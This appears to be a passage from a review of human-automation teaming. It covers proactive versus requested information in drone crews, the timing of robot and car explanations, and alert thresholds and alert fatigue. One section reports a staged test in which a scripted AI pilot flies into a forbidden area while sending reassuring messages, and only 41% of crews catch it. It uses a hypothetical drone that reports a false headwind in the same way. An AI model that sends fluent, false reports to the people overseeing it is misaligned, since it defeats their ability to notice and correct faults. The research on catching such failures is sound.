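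Butchibabu defines the ratio slightly differently, as total communications divided by requests, and takes values above one to mean that a team pushes more than it pulls. That interpretation suits the first version better, because requests are themselves communications, so Butchibabu's ratio can never fall below one.

Neither version measures whether the information was useful. If the second crew's navigator sent the altitude limit three times, the first version would rise from 4 to 6, but the crew would know nothing more.

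### A software pilot in the third seat

Nancy Cooke's laboratory in Arizona has used a simulated version of this drone task for years. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes crews that fly 40-minute missions and communicate by text chat. Each member has information the others lack. At every target, the navigator should tell the pilot about the waypoint, the pilot and photographer should agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer should report whether the picture was good.

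The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a program to act as the pilot in a drone crew. It used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and skill, and had about 2,400 rules and a 58,000-word vocabulary. In test runs with simple software partners, its piloting score averaged 889 out of 1,000, above the average for human pilots. It handled language less well, so the researchers gave its human partners templates for their messages.

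They then compared 30 crews over five missions. The pilot was the software in ten crews, a novice participant in another ten, and an expert in the remaining ten. The expert was a member of the research team who followed a script for passing and requesting information at the right time.

| Pilot | Status updates | Questions about others' status, first and last mission | Repeated requests | Team score |
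|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 14.9 | 5.5, 5.8 | 0.71 | 293 |
| Novice | 19.3 | 14.2, 7.4 | 0.47 | 249 |
| Expert | 25.5 | 17.9, 12.7 | 0.41 | 398 |

The crews with the expert scored significantly higher than the others. The software and novice crews did not differ significantly on this score, but the software crews took longer to photograph each target. The software's own piloting score fell to 608 once it had human partners, compared with 765 for the novices. In four missions it stopped interacting with its crew, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

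In Cooke and colleagues' counts, the software crews sent fewer status updates than the other crews and asked far fewer questions. These counts don't support their description of the software crews as pulling more than they pushed. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2017), in *Team situation awareness within the context of human-autonomy teaming*, also found that crews with a software pilot pushed and pulled less than all-human crews. Across both kinds of crew, pushing had a stronger positive link with performance than pulling did.

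The counts also show a problem with the anticipation ratio. Dividing status updates by the average number of questions in the first and last missions gives about 2.6 for the software crews, 1.8 for the novices and 1.7 for the experts. This rough version leaves out suggestions and planning, but it ranks the best crews last. A crew can have a high ratio because its members anticipate one another's needs or because they have stopped asking questions.

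### When the pilot volunteers nothing

*Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cooke, 2019), a set of conference slides, reproduces part of a chat between the software pilot and its crew. All three of the pilot's messages are questions. It asks for the effective radius of one waypoint and gets an answer after 32 seconds. It asks what comes after the next waypoint and waits 56 seconds. When it asks the same thing about a later waypoint, the navigator takes 140 seconds to reply. The navigator could have sent the route in advance, and the aircraft kept flying during each wait.

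The software pilot's habits may have spread to its human teammates. Bhatti (2021) writes in *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust* that the 2017 findings indicate the teammates stop pushing information when the pilot does. Cooke calls a teammate's influence on the rest of the crew "entrainment", and she points out that the expert pilot raised the whole crew's coordination in the same way.

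The humans may also have been silent because they had to phrase messages for a program that understood a limited range of sentences, which makes it more work to volunteer anything. Believing that the pilot was a machine doesn't seem to be enough to cause the silence. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 crews that their human pilot was a computer. Those crews made more suggestions than the others, 696 against 511, though the difference was not statistically significant and 90% of the people told this said later that they had suspected a human.

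If the habit does spread, a pull-only design could reduce what the operator tells the agent as well as what the agent tells her. For example, the operator of drone 4 might hear from a colleague that the air over the river is calm. If her drones only tell her things when she asks, she may be less likely to think of telling them.

The difference between crews was clearer when the researchers added new targets without warning during the missions. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2019) reports that crews with the software pilot coordinated significantly less well over these targets than all-human crews, which the researchers blamed on a lack of anticipation. But the 2016 report found no significant difference between software and novice crews in how many of these surprises they dealt with, and only the expert's crews stood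 out.

### Broken screens and a broken pilot

The next experiment in the series looked at crews when the technology failed. Twenty-two crews of two participants flew ten missions over two sessions, one to two weeks apart. A hidden experimenter played the "AI" pilot. From the second mission on, the researchers planned two failures in every mission, one of a display and one of the pilot.

A display failure might remove the altitude and speed from the pilot's screen, so that the pilot had to get them from the photographer. The pilot failures came in three types:

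- It kept asking a question that a teammate had already answered.
- It flew on to the next waypoint before the photographer had taken the picture.
- It misunderstood its instructions and, for example, kept adjusting its altitude for the wrong target.

The crew had limited time to fix the problem and still get a good photograph. They could fix it by volunteering the missing information or by asking for it.

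The researchers sorted the crews afterwards into eight high, seven medium and seven low performers. They counted status updates, suggestions and planning ahead as pushing, and questions and repeated requests as pulling. The table gives average messages per minute and the ratio calculated from these averages.

| Crews | | No failure | Display failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High performers | Pushing | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
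| | Pulling | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| | Ratio | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Medium performers | Pushing | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| | Pulling | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| | Ratio | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Low performers | Pushing | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| | Pulling | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| | Ratio | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

High-performing crews pushed information the most in every condition, and their rate was 73% higher when the pilot failed than in normal flight. Low performers pushed more during failures than in normal flight, but no more when the pilot failed than when a screen failed. The researchers interpreted this as better crews matching their communication to the difficulty of the problem.

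They had also expected good crews to ask less as failures became harder. Instead, high performers doubled their rate of questions when the pilot failed, and asked significantly more than medium performers did. The ratio therefore fell during failures among high and medium performers, the opposite of what research on human teams would predict. Pushing rose while pulling dipped only in the missions that combined the most severe failure of each kind.

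One explanation is that a teammate can anticipate only what she understands. In normal flight, the navigator knows what the pilot needs because the task repeats at every target. When the pilot starts adjusting its altitude for no visible reason, the navigator has to ask before she can help, much as the drone operator would.

### Other ways to get the same numbers

The study's design caused part of the rise in both rates. In the first type of pilot failure, the pilot repeated a question, and the researchers counted the pilot's messages along with the humans', so the hidden experimenter's script produced some of the extra pulling. The remedy for two of the three types was to send the pilot information, often for the second time, which counts as pushing. The researchers acknowledged that their manipulation and their measurements partly overlapped.

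Speed could also explain some of the difference between crews. The rate is the number of messages divided by the minutes a crew spent on the problem. If every crew needs the same eight pushed messages to fix a fault, a crew that takes 4 minutes pushes 2.0 a minute and one that takes 5 minutes 20 seconds pushes 1.5. Those are almost exactly the rates of the high and low performers during pilot failures. The total number of messages did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers concluded that the effects were specific to pushing and pulling, but the totals would also be equal if the crews differed only in speed.

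An algorithm grouped the crews by their scores and by how many failures they had overcome. Overcoming a failure required the right message to reach the right person, so some link between communication and group was built in. The plot the researchers used to choose the number of groups had bends at two and four, but they chose three. Cooke's slides divide 20 crews from the experiment into six high, eight average and six low performers. The later division has two more crews but one fewer in the average group, so at least one crew changed group.

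Even if better crews do push more, their skill could cause the pushing rather than result from it, because people who find the task easy have attention to spare for thinking about what a partner needs. Pushing also didn't clearly save effort. According to Cooke's slides, both the high and low performers reported a higher workload than the average performers.

Some pushed messages may also do no good. In the earlier experiment with the supposed computer pilot, crews that made more suggestions, which count as pushed messages here, handled their targets less well. People probably made more suggestions when things were going badly.

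### What a pilot says while it fails

Cooke's slides also report that crews overcame 65% of display failures and 64% of pilot failures. Over the missions, crews got better at overcoming display failures and worse at overcoming pilot failures. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the researchers staged an attack in which the pilot flew into a forbidden area while sending normal-sounding messages to its crew. 41% of crews overcame it.

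This is the case in the drone-crew experiments most like drone 4, whose reports are also fluent and wrong. The lower figure doesn't prove that the reassuring messages caused the trouble, because each crew faced the attack once, at the end of a long day, and the attack differed from the other failures in several ways.

### Unasked information as a sign of trust

Someone who tells you what you need before you ask seems dependable, so Bhatti proposed using volunteered information to measure trust. If the two go together, researchers could track trust minute by minute in the chat instead of interrupting the crew with a questionnaire. He used chat logs and trust questionnaires from 28 crews in another experiment. Each crew flew one normal mission and then four with failures, and an experimenter again played the AI pilot.

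Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task*, report that people volunteered more information in the missions with failures. They conclude that trust between the two humans tended to rise along with it, while trust in the pilot fell. They say the direction of cause is unclear. People may trust a partner who keeps them informed, or share more with a partner they trust. The normal mission also always came first, so trust may have risen because the two humans had spent more time together. One result conflicts with the reported rise, since navigators trusted photographers more in the normal mission than in the later ones.

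When Bhatti compared individual crews in his thesis, the direct correlations between volunteered messages and trust were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. They were −0.02 and 0.06 for what navigators told photographers, and 0.17 for what photographers told navigators when there were failures. In a more elaborate model, which allowed the relationship to be nonlinear and to differ between missions, the link was positive when there were failures and slightly negative when there weren't. That model explained only 10.9% of the variation in trust, so chat logs are a weak basis for estimating trust.

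The pilot's case shows why the measure could mislead. Navigators volunteered more to the pilot than anyone volunteered to anyone else, because the pilot needed the route to fly. They volunteered the most in the missions in which people came to trust the pilot less. Frequent unprompted instructions to an agent can mean that the sender no longer expects it to manage alone.

These missions don't test whether an agent earns trust by volunteering information, because the scripted pilot only answered questions. Nearly all the anticipation in the data came from humans. The controlled comparison by Chiou's team is still the better evidence on agents that explain themselves unasked.

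### A partner who asks at the right time

The comparison of software, novice and expert pilots is the strongest evidence in this group, because the researchers set the type of pilot in advance instead of sorting crews by their results. It supports good communication in general more than volunteering in particular. Cooke and colleagues describe the expert as both pushing and pulling, and say that the expert asked the others scripted questions so that information arrived in time for each target. The expert's crews sent more updates and asked more questions than the other crews. The expert was also a better pilot, with a piloting score of 854, so some of the crews' advantage did not come from messages.

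Cooke's slides describe a hospital use of the same idea, from Sandra Hinski's 2017 dissertation on teams that resuscitate patients. The team relies on push, and the leader pulls when an expected message doesn't arrive. She spends five to ten minutes beforehand learning what she should hear and when. The nurse should give her the patient's history as soon as she arrives, and if he doesn't, she asks for it. If more than ten seconds pass between identifying the heart rhythm and giving the drug or shock, she asks for the drug or shock directly.

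A rule of this kind avoids one weakness of asking, because the leader doesn't have to notice anything odd before she speaks. She only has to know what should have arrived by now. A drone operator could apply it by expecting a short report from each drone at every turn and questioning any drone that doesn't send one. This would catch a drone that has stopped reporting, but it would miss drone 4, which would report on time and give the headwind as its reason.

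## Explanations given before or after the event

Drone 4's reason would be just as false two minutes before the turn as at the turn, but the operator could do more about it if she heard it earlier.

| When the reason arrives | What she can still do |
|---|---|
| Two minutes before the turn | Check drone 2's wind reading and forbid the detour |
| At the turn | Order drone 4 home |
| After it no longer has the charge to fly home | Choose where it comes down |
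| After the crash | Replace the sensor and treat the next "headwind" with suspicion |

An explanation given in advance gives her more time to intervene. In the earlier example, she needed 50 seconds to understand a message and give an order after noticing it. She has three minutes after the turn, so a label that appears at the turn leaves her 130 seconds to notice it, and a message two minutes before the turn leaves her 250. If she takes 60 seconds on average to notice, the earlier message raises her chance of saving the drone from 89% to 98%. If a day of harmless detours has slowed her average to 150 seconds, it raises her chance from 58% to 81%. Explanations that arrive after the last useful moment can only help her diagnose the fault or decide better next time.

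Software can only announce what it has information about or can predict. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, point out that a car needs information about the road 300 to 800 metres ahead to give 30 seconds' warning in a city. They consider it unrealistic to expect a car to predict 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light.

### A robot that checks its assumptions

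Robots can predict some of their own failures. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, worked with a robot that picks up a screw and puts it in a tray. Its controller was a behaviour tree, a program that divides a goal into subgoals, steps and actions. An ordinary behaviour tree registers a failure only when an action fails, and records which action failed but not why. If the robot can't pick up a screw, the screw may be out of reach or something may be blocking the camera, and a person needs to know which in order to help.

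The researchers added assumption checkers, parts of the tree that each test one condition the task depends on. While the robot looks for a screw, one checker continuously tests whether the camera is supplying new images. Others test a condition before an action starts or check afterward whether it had the right result. When an assumption fails, the robot can name it before trying an action that would probably fail.

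Drone 4 could use a checker like this to make the comparison that the operator would otherwise have to make from the wind bars on the map. It could then send "wind reading doesn't match ground speed" instead of reporting the false headwind. But LeMasurier's team inserted its checkers by hand, and the checkers would still miss a fault that breaks none of the listed assumptions.

In an online experiment, 186 people each watched three videos in which the robot failed because an experimenter had interfered with its surroundings. Each person saw three kinds of failure and three kinds of message:

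- **No cause:** the robot said only that it could not complete its task.
- **After the failure:** it named the subgoal and the action that had failed, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw."
- **Before the failure:** it named the broken assumption and the subgoal it would therefore be unable to complete.

Afterwards, the viewers chose the cause of the failure from a list.

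| Failure | Named the true cause: no cause given | After the failure | Before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin during the search | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

They also rated the robot from one to seven.

| Average rating | No cause given | After the failure | Before the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
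| Intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Trust | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| The explanation helped me understand | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
| It came at an appropriate time | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| It should have come sooner | 4.71 | 4.91 | 3.74 |

The early explanation did significantly better than the late one in every row of both tables, and 127 of the 186 viewers preferred it. Both robots spoke without being asked, so the preference can't be due to who started the exchange.

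### Earlier or better informed

The early message was also more informative, because it gave the cause, while the late message gave only the action that had failed. When the bin was empty, 52% of the people who heard the late message concluded that the bin held screws the robot couldn't detect, which is a natural reading of "not able to detect screw". People might have understood the robot just as well if it had checked its assumptions but named the broken one only after it failed. To separate timing from content, researchers would have to give the same sentence at both moments.

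What a robot says seems to affect even how people judge its timing. The robot that gave no cause and the robot that explained after failing spoke at the same point, but viewers rated the timing of the one that explained as significantly more appropriate. Their ratings of whether the message should have come sooner did not differ significantly between the two robots.

The viewers also couldn't intervene, so the experiment couldn't show whether early explanations bring help sooner. Several viewers thought some delay was reasonable if the robot was trying to solve the problem itself first.

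### Announcing the next action

Zhu and Williams (2020) studied explanations that robots give before acting and found that these explanations were positively related to trust. Zhu's (2020) master's thesis, *Effects of Proactive Explanations by Autonomous Systems on Human-Robot Trust*, describes such an experiment. Participants played a computer game in which they spent four kinds of resources, while a small robot behind them "collected" the resources by turning to face one of four coloured blocks. Participants had to turn around to see which resource it was collecting. The robot sometimes switched resources on its own. In one session it said nothing about this, in another it announced what it would collect next, and in a third it also explained why.

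| | Silent | What it will do | What and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trust from before the experiment (scale of about 0 to 10) | −0.40 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Share of time spent turned towards the robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The trust figures come from 21 people. There was strong evidence that trust was higher with reasons than with silence, and moderate evidence that it was higher with plain announcements than with silence. The experiment couldn't settle whether reasons raised trust more than plain announcements did, and some participants found the reasons wordy.

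The monitoring figures come from 17 people and are less certain. A direct comparison suggested that people monitored the agent less when it gave reasons than when it was silent, but the overall test of the three sessions was inconclusive. One passage of the thesis calls the change an increase, although the thesis's table and discussion both show a decrease.

Turning around was a form of pull, and the announcements seem to have replaced some of it. That saves effort when the robot is right, but it would be a problem with drone 4, because an operator who has already heard about a headwind has less reason to check the map. Zhu's robot never explained itself after acting, so the experiment compares advance explanations only with silence and can't show that they are better than explanations given afterward.

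### What a car should say before it brakes

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) varied the content of a message but kept its timing the same. Sixty-four students drove a simulated 12-kilometre course in a car that braked by itself when something suddenly blocked the road. Depending on the group, a voice told them what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both or nothing.

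Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both parts. This was the only one of six measures of safe driving, including collisions and speeding, that differed significantly. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car. This one difference is modest evidence, but it suggests that an accurate advance message can make people drive worse.

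Drivers accepted the system more when they heard the reason. The researchers also report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, even though they drove most safely with it. The result about feelings is doubtful, because the printed averages would mean the opposite on the scale the paper describes.

The messages and the braking came about a second apart, too little time for a driver to object. At best, the messages could prepare drivers for the braking.

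### Before, after or with permission

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, compared explanations given at different times. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated car that did all the driving and never asked them to take over. Each person took four drives with three unexpected events each. The car gave no explanation, explained seven seconds before acting, explained within a second after acting, or explained what it was about to do and then asked for permission.

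People reported significantly more trust when the explanation came before the action than in any of the other three conditions. Average trust across the "before" and "after" drives was no higher than in the silent drive. Anxiety and workload didn't differ significantly between the four conditions.

The preference results are less clear. Du and colleagues count them as support for explaining before the event rather than after it, but the significant comparisons they list show only that people preferred the early explanation to silence and to the request for permission.

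When people ranked the drives by trust, they ranked asking for permission about the same as explaining beforehand. On the questionnaire, however, they rated the car that asked for permission as less trustworthy and less intelligent than the one that explained beforehand. Asking for permission makes the best use of an early explanation because it lets the person say no, but it may also make the car seem uncertain.

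The paper lists different events for each condition. For example, the drive with late explanations included a truck that stopped abruptly, while the drive with early ones included an oversized vehicle that made the car slow down. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the events.

Du and colleagues think earlier studies disagreed because they gave explanations at different times. Three experiments that gave explanations in advance found benefits. Körber and colleagues (2018), who gave the reason after the car had requested a takeover, found no significant gain in trust, although drivers felt they understood the system better. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, cite Haspiel and colleagues for a similar preference for explanations before the action. Haspiel also worked on Du's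 experiment, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

### Advance notice without a reason

Wiehr's team came closest to separating the effect of early notice from the effect of giving a reason. Twenty-three drivers played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards a construction zone, where another vehicle was behaving dangerously. A beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, classifies takeovers with at least 15 seconds' notice as low urgency, so these drivers had fairly ample time. They ranked four versions from one (best) to four (worst).

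| Version | Average rank | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then the reason | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| General notice 30 seconds before the zone, then the beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Notice with the reason 30 seconds before the zone, then the beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Both versions with early notice ranked significantly higher than both versions without it. Adding the reason made no significant difference to the ranking, with or without early notice. One driver said the reason given after the beep distracted him so much that he forgot he was supposed to take over.

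Trust didn't differ significantly between the versions. The researchers had planned for 48 participants, but the pandemic stopped the study at 23, so the study could have missed small effects. It reports drivers' preferences and feelings, but not how well they took over control.

### Taking over in time and taking over well

A quick takeover isn't necessarily safe, as some of the earlier takeover studies found when drivers had little time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier work showing that drivers' mental load and understanding of the situation also affect takeover quality. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measures quality by the shortest time to collision, the largest steering angle, and the strongest acceleration and braking between the takeover request and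 the lane change.

Wiehr's team cites two studies in which drivers behaved better when they got information earlier. In one, drivers who heard an alert ahead of time looked at the road more before the handover and left their other task sooner. In the other, drivers who got an early explanation of the right manoeuvre responded faster and had longer times to collision. That explanation told drivers what to do, which is more help than a reason alone.

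Recent results are mixed. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026), a dataset from a simulator study with 64 drivers, compares a basic interface with one that adds explanations. The explanations didn't significantly shorten takeover times, but they might have improved the takeovers in other ways.

In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 45 people who watched road videos and responded to takeover cues. Task-specific cues led to better takeovers than general ones, but the advantage shrank when people had to make another decision between the cue and the takeover. This is a risk of explaining early. The drone operator might read that drone 4 will turn in two minutes, go back to the drone beside the school and forget the message before the turn. Keeping the message on the map until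 then would reduce that risk.

An explanation given after the event can also influence people's behaviour if they still need to act. In *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving* (2025), 46 drivers read one of several text messages after a simulated car had overridden their control, and the messages affected their behaviour and their ratings. The drivers still had to work out what had happened and regain their awareness of the road.

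Ratings were a poor guide here too. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with a version that had none. The 225 online participants gave higher ratings when they had information, but abstract information didn't improve their measured situation awareness.

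People fairly consistently prefer to hear from a machine before it acts or fails. Two of the experiments also found that people trusted early explanations more than late ones, although LeMasurier's early messages had better content and Du's drives had different events. The argument that early explanations help people act in time rests mainly on time-budget calculations and a few driving studies that measured behaviour. None of these experiments gave people the same reason before and after an agent's mistake and then measured whether they corrected it in time. An early message would help the operator of drone 4 only if she doubted the headwind, and early explanations tend to increase trust, which could make her less likely to doubt it.

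## Alerts as selective push

Early announcements don't help a drone operator who has stopped reading them. Alerts fall between constant push and pull. The system interrupts her only when a condition it monitors becomes true.

An alert for drone 4's fault would have five parts. The monitored signal could be the gap between the ends of the wind bars. The threshold is the size of gap that triggers the alert, such as 6 metres per second. The message might read "drone 4: wind reading doesn't match ground speed." The interruption is the sound or flash that takes her attention from the drone beside the school. The response is what she does next, such as checking drone 2's reading and ordering drone 4 home.

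According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. A battery alert 40 seconds before drone 4's last chance to fly home would be too late, because the operator needs 50 seconds to understand a message and give the order.

### Thresholds and rare faults

Gusts and delayed readings cause a small gap even in a healthy drone, so no threshold perfectly separates healthy drones from faulty ones. Suppose the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres per second, centred on 0 for a healthy sensor and 9 for a faulty one.

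| Threshold | Faults that trigger an alert | Harmless detours that trigger an alert | Share of alerts that are real if 1 detour in 1,000 is faulty | Share if 1 in 10,000 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 97.7% | 15.9% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 6 m/s | 84.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| 9 m/s | 50% | 0.13% | 27% | 3.6% |

The last two columns come from this formula, where h is the share of faults that trigger an alert, f is the share of harmless detours that do, and b is the base rate, meaning the share of all detours that come from a fault:

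share of alerts that are real = (h × b) ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

In the middle row, 100 of every 100,000 detours come from a fault. The detector catches 84 of these, but it also goes off for 2.3% of the 99,900 harmless detours, producing about 2,270 false alerts, so only 84 of about 2,360 alerts are real. If faults become ten times rarer, the detector catches about 8 and still produces about as many false alerts.

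By the earlier calculation of when to ask, checking a detour in a busy moment is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1 in 200. With the 6-metre threshold and the higher fault rate, the operator should check every alert, although 27 out of 28 are false. With the lower fault rate, she should ignore them while she is busy. Better sensor maintenance could therefore give her a good reason to ignore alerts from a detector that hasn't changed. Raising the threshold to 9 metres would make the alerts worth checking again, but the detector would then miss half the faults.

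Real systems can have similar proportions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92% of these alerts as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

### Alarm floods

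The calculation treats each alert separately, but in an emergency one event can trigger many. In July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* estimates that alarms arrived every two or three seconds for several hours, during which several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. The vessel overfilled, leading to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

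A major nuclear incident can produce between 50 and 300 alarms a minute, according to an estimate by Hickling (1992) cited in Stanton et al.'s *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*. As one part of the plant upsets the next, each consequence crosses its own threshold and triggers another alarm. These alarms arrive when operators have the least attention to spare, because they have to keep the plant safe while they look for the cause. Unexpected events also increase the need to coordinate with other people, as Woods and Patterson (2000) describe in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*.

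If a storm reached all six drones and each triggered five alerts, the operator would receive 30 at once, including drone 4's wind alert. The software could combine them into a single message about the storm, but it might then treat drone 4's faulty reading as part of the storm and hide the one alert that needed a different response.

### Habitual dismissal

Hospitals have the best records of how often people dismiss alerts. A clinician overrides an alert by going ahead with the prescription it warns about. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems (2024)* pooled 16 articles and found that physicians overrode 90% of drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, put the rate at 79.8%, and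 individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. Their review was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. The two reviews pooled different studies, so the lower figure doesn't show that clinicians have become more attentive.

A high override rate doesn't prove that people are dismissing alerts out of habit. If only 3.6% of alerts are real, an operator with perfect judgement would override the other 96.4%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to identify alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also suggest comparing types of alert, since clinicians with alert fatigue would tend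 to override every type at similar rates, while a high rate for one type could mean that clinicians misjudge its importance or that it is poorly designed.

More recent figures show that results depend heavily on what the system lets people do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software at a Shanghai hospital had flagged in 2024.

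| Alert level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions that the hospital did not issue |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or write down a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The levels probably also covered problems of different seriousness, so the extra effort of ignoring a warning can't explain the whole difference. But a reminder that doctors could ignore without extra effort had almost no effect.

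People do respond to some frequent alerts. After the Shanghai pharmacists revised the children's dosage rule for a nasal spray, the number of spray prescriptions flagged each month rose from between two and four to 3,022. Over the year, doctors withdrew or changed 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions. The alert concerned one dose that was easy to correct.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers another narrow alert, for patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted it 63% of the time, but only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before. They may have trusted the patient's history over the alert, as an operator might trust a drone that had safely made the same detour all week.

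Some designers go back to pull. The hospital system in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* shows the results of several checks only when a physician presses a button. This avoids interrupting physicians, but they have to remember to press it.

### When software should interrupt

The software can take over some of the calculation the operator makes when she decides whether to ask. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a rule for this in LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule appointments. A program should act unasked only when the expected value of acting is higher than that of staying quiet. The two are equal at a threshold probability, p*, that the user needs the help:

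p* = cost of a needless interruption ÷ (cost of a needless interruption + benefit of a needed one)

Horvitz also considered a third option, in which the program asks the user before acting. The drone software could stay silent, alert the operator, or send drone 4 home by itself. The losses below are invented, with the drone again worth $2,000, a busy operator's attention again costing $10, and a needless recall costing $40.

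| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | $2,000 | $0 |
| Alert the operator | $10 | $10 |
| Send the drone home | $0 | $40 |

The software should alert her rather than stay silent when the chance of a fault is above 0.5%, and send the drone home without consulting her when it is above 75%. In a quiet hour, when her attention costs $1, these thresholds become 0.05% and 97.5%, so the software should consult her about almost everything. When she is busy, it should stay silent more often and also act on its own more often, which gives it the most freedom when she is least able to check it.

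Horvitz noted that a user's concentration on another task raises the threshold for an agent to act, while being rushed can lower it, because going without needed help then does more harm. An operator with a full map and a failing drone is both concentrating and rushed, so the two effects may work against each other.

The software has to estimate the chance of a fault, the harm of interrupting her now and the harm of staying silent, and each estimate can be wrong. LookOut used a text classifier to judge whether a user wanted to schedule something. Its developers first trained it on about 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant messages. If only one in 20 of a user's messages concerns a meeting, a classifier trained on an even split may overestimate the chance that a message is relevant unless someone corrects for the base rate. For the other two estimates, LookOut used default values that users could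 change. Drone 4's planning software treats the headwind as real, so it would estimate almost no chance of a fault and, under the rule, stay silent. The rule only helps if the estimate draws on independent evidence, such as the gap between the wind bars.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting (1999)* applies similar reasoning to timing and weighs the harm of delaying an email alert against the disruption of interrupting. For drone 4, suppose the operator notices an alert within 10 seconds and then takes the usual 50 to act on it. The software could hold the alert for up to five minutes of a six-minute budget while she lands the drone beside the school, but for only two minutes of a three-minute budget.

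Horvitz based LookOut's timing on measurements of how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tool themselves. This time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve, and LookOut waited accordingly before offering help. The delay adapted to reading time, which is only one part of workload, and Horvitz reports no comparison of how users performed with and without it. Verhagen's adaptive robot cut its messages according to the clock. Neither test shows whether timing alerts to an operator's actual workload helps her intervene.

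### Alerts that show how likely a fault is

An alert with one threshold looks the same whether the evidence of a fault is strong or weak. A likelihood alarm adds a second, higher threshold. In the drone example, a gap of 6 to 9 metres per second could produce an amber warning and a larger gap a red alarm. If one detour in 1,000 is faulty, 1.6% of the warnings and 27% of the alarms would indicate real faults. The operator gets the same number of alerts but knows which ones to check first.

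*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) tested this idea with 60 people who ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while software checked a container of the product every eight seconds. Some participants received a single kind of alarm, 68 times per 100 containers. The others received the same number of alerts, divided into 52 warnings and 16 alarms, and 14 of the 16 alarms were right. Half the participants in each group could also click to see the raw data, which showed for certain whether the container was faulty.

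| Response | Single alarm | Graded: warning | Graded: alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, with no way to check | About two-thirds | 31% | 99% |
| Checked the data first, when possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |

Participants with graded alerts trusted the system more and filled more orders correctly, whether or not they could check. They also made fewer wrong decisions about containers when they couldn't check, but both groups made equally few when they could. The paper's abstract also reports that checking reduced the number of orders only for people with the single alarm, but the difference in this effect between the groups was not statistically significant.

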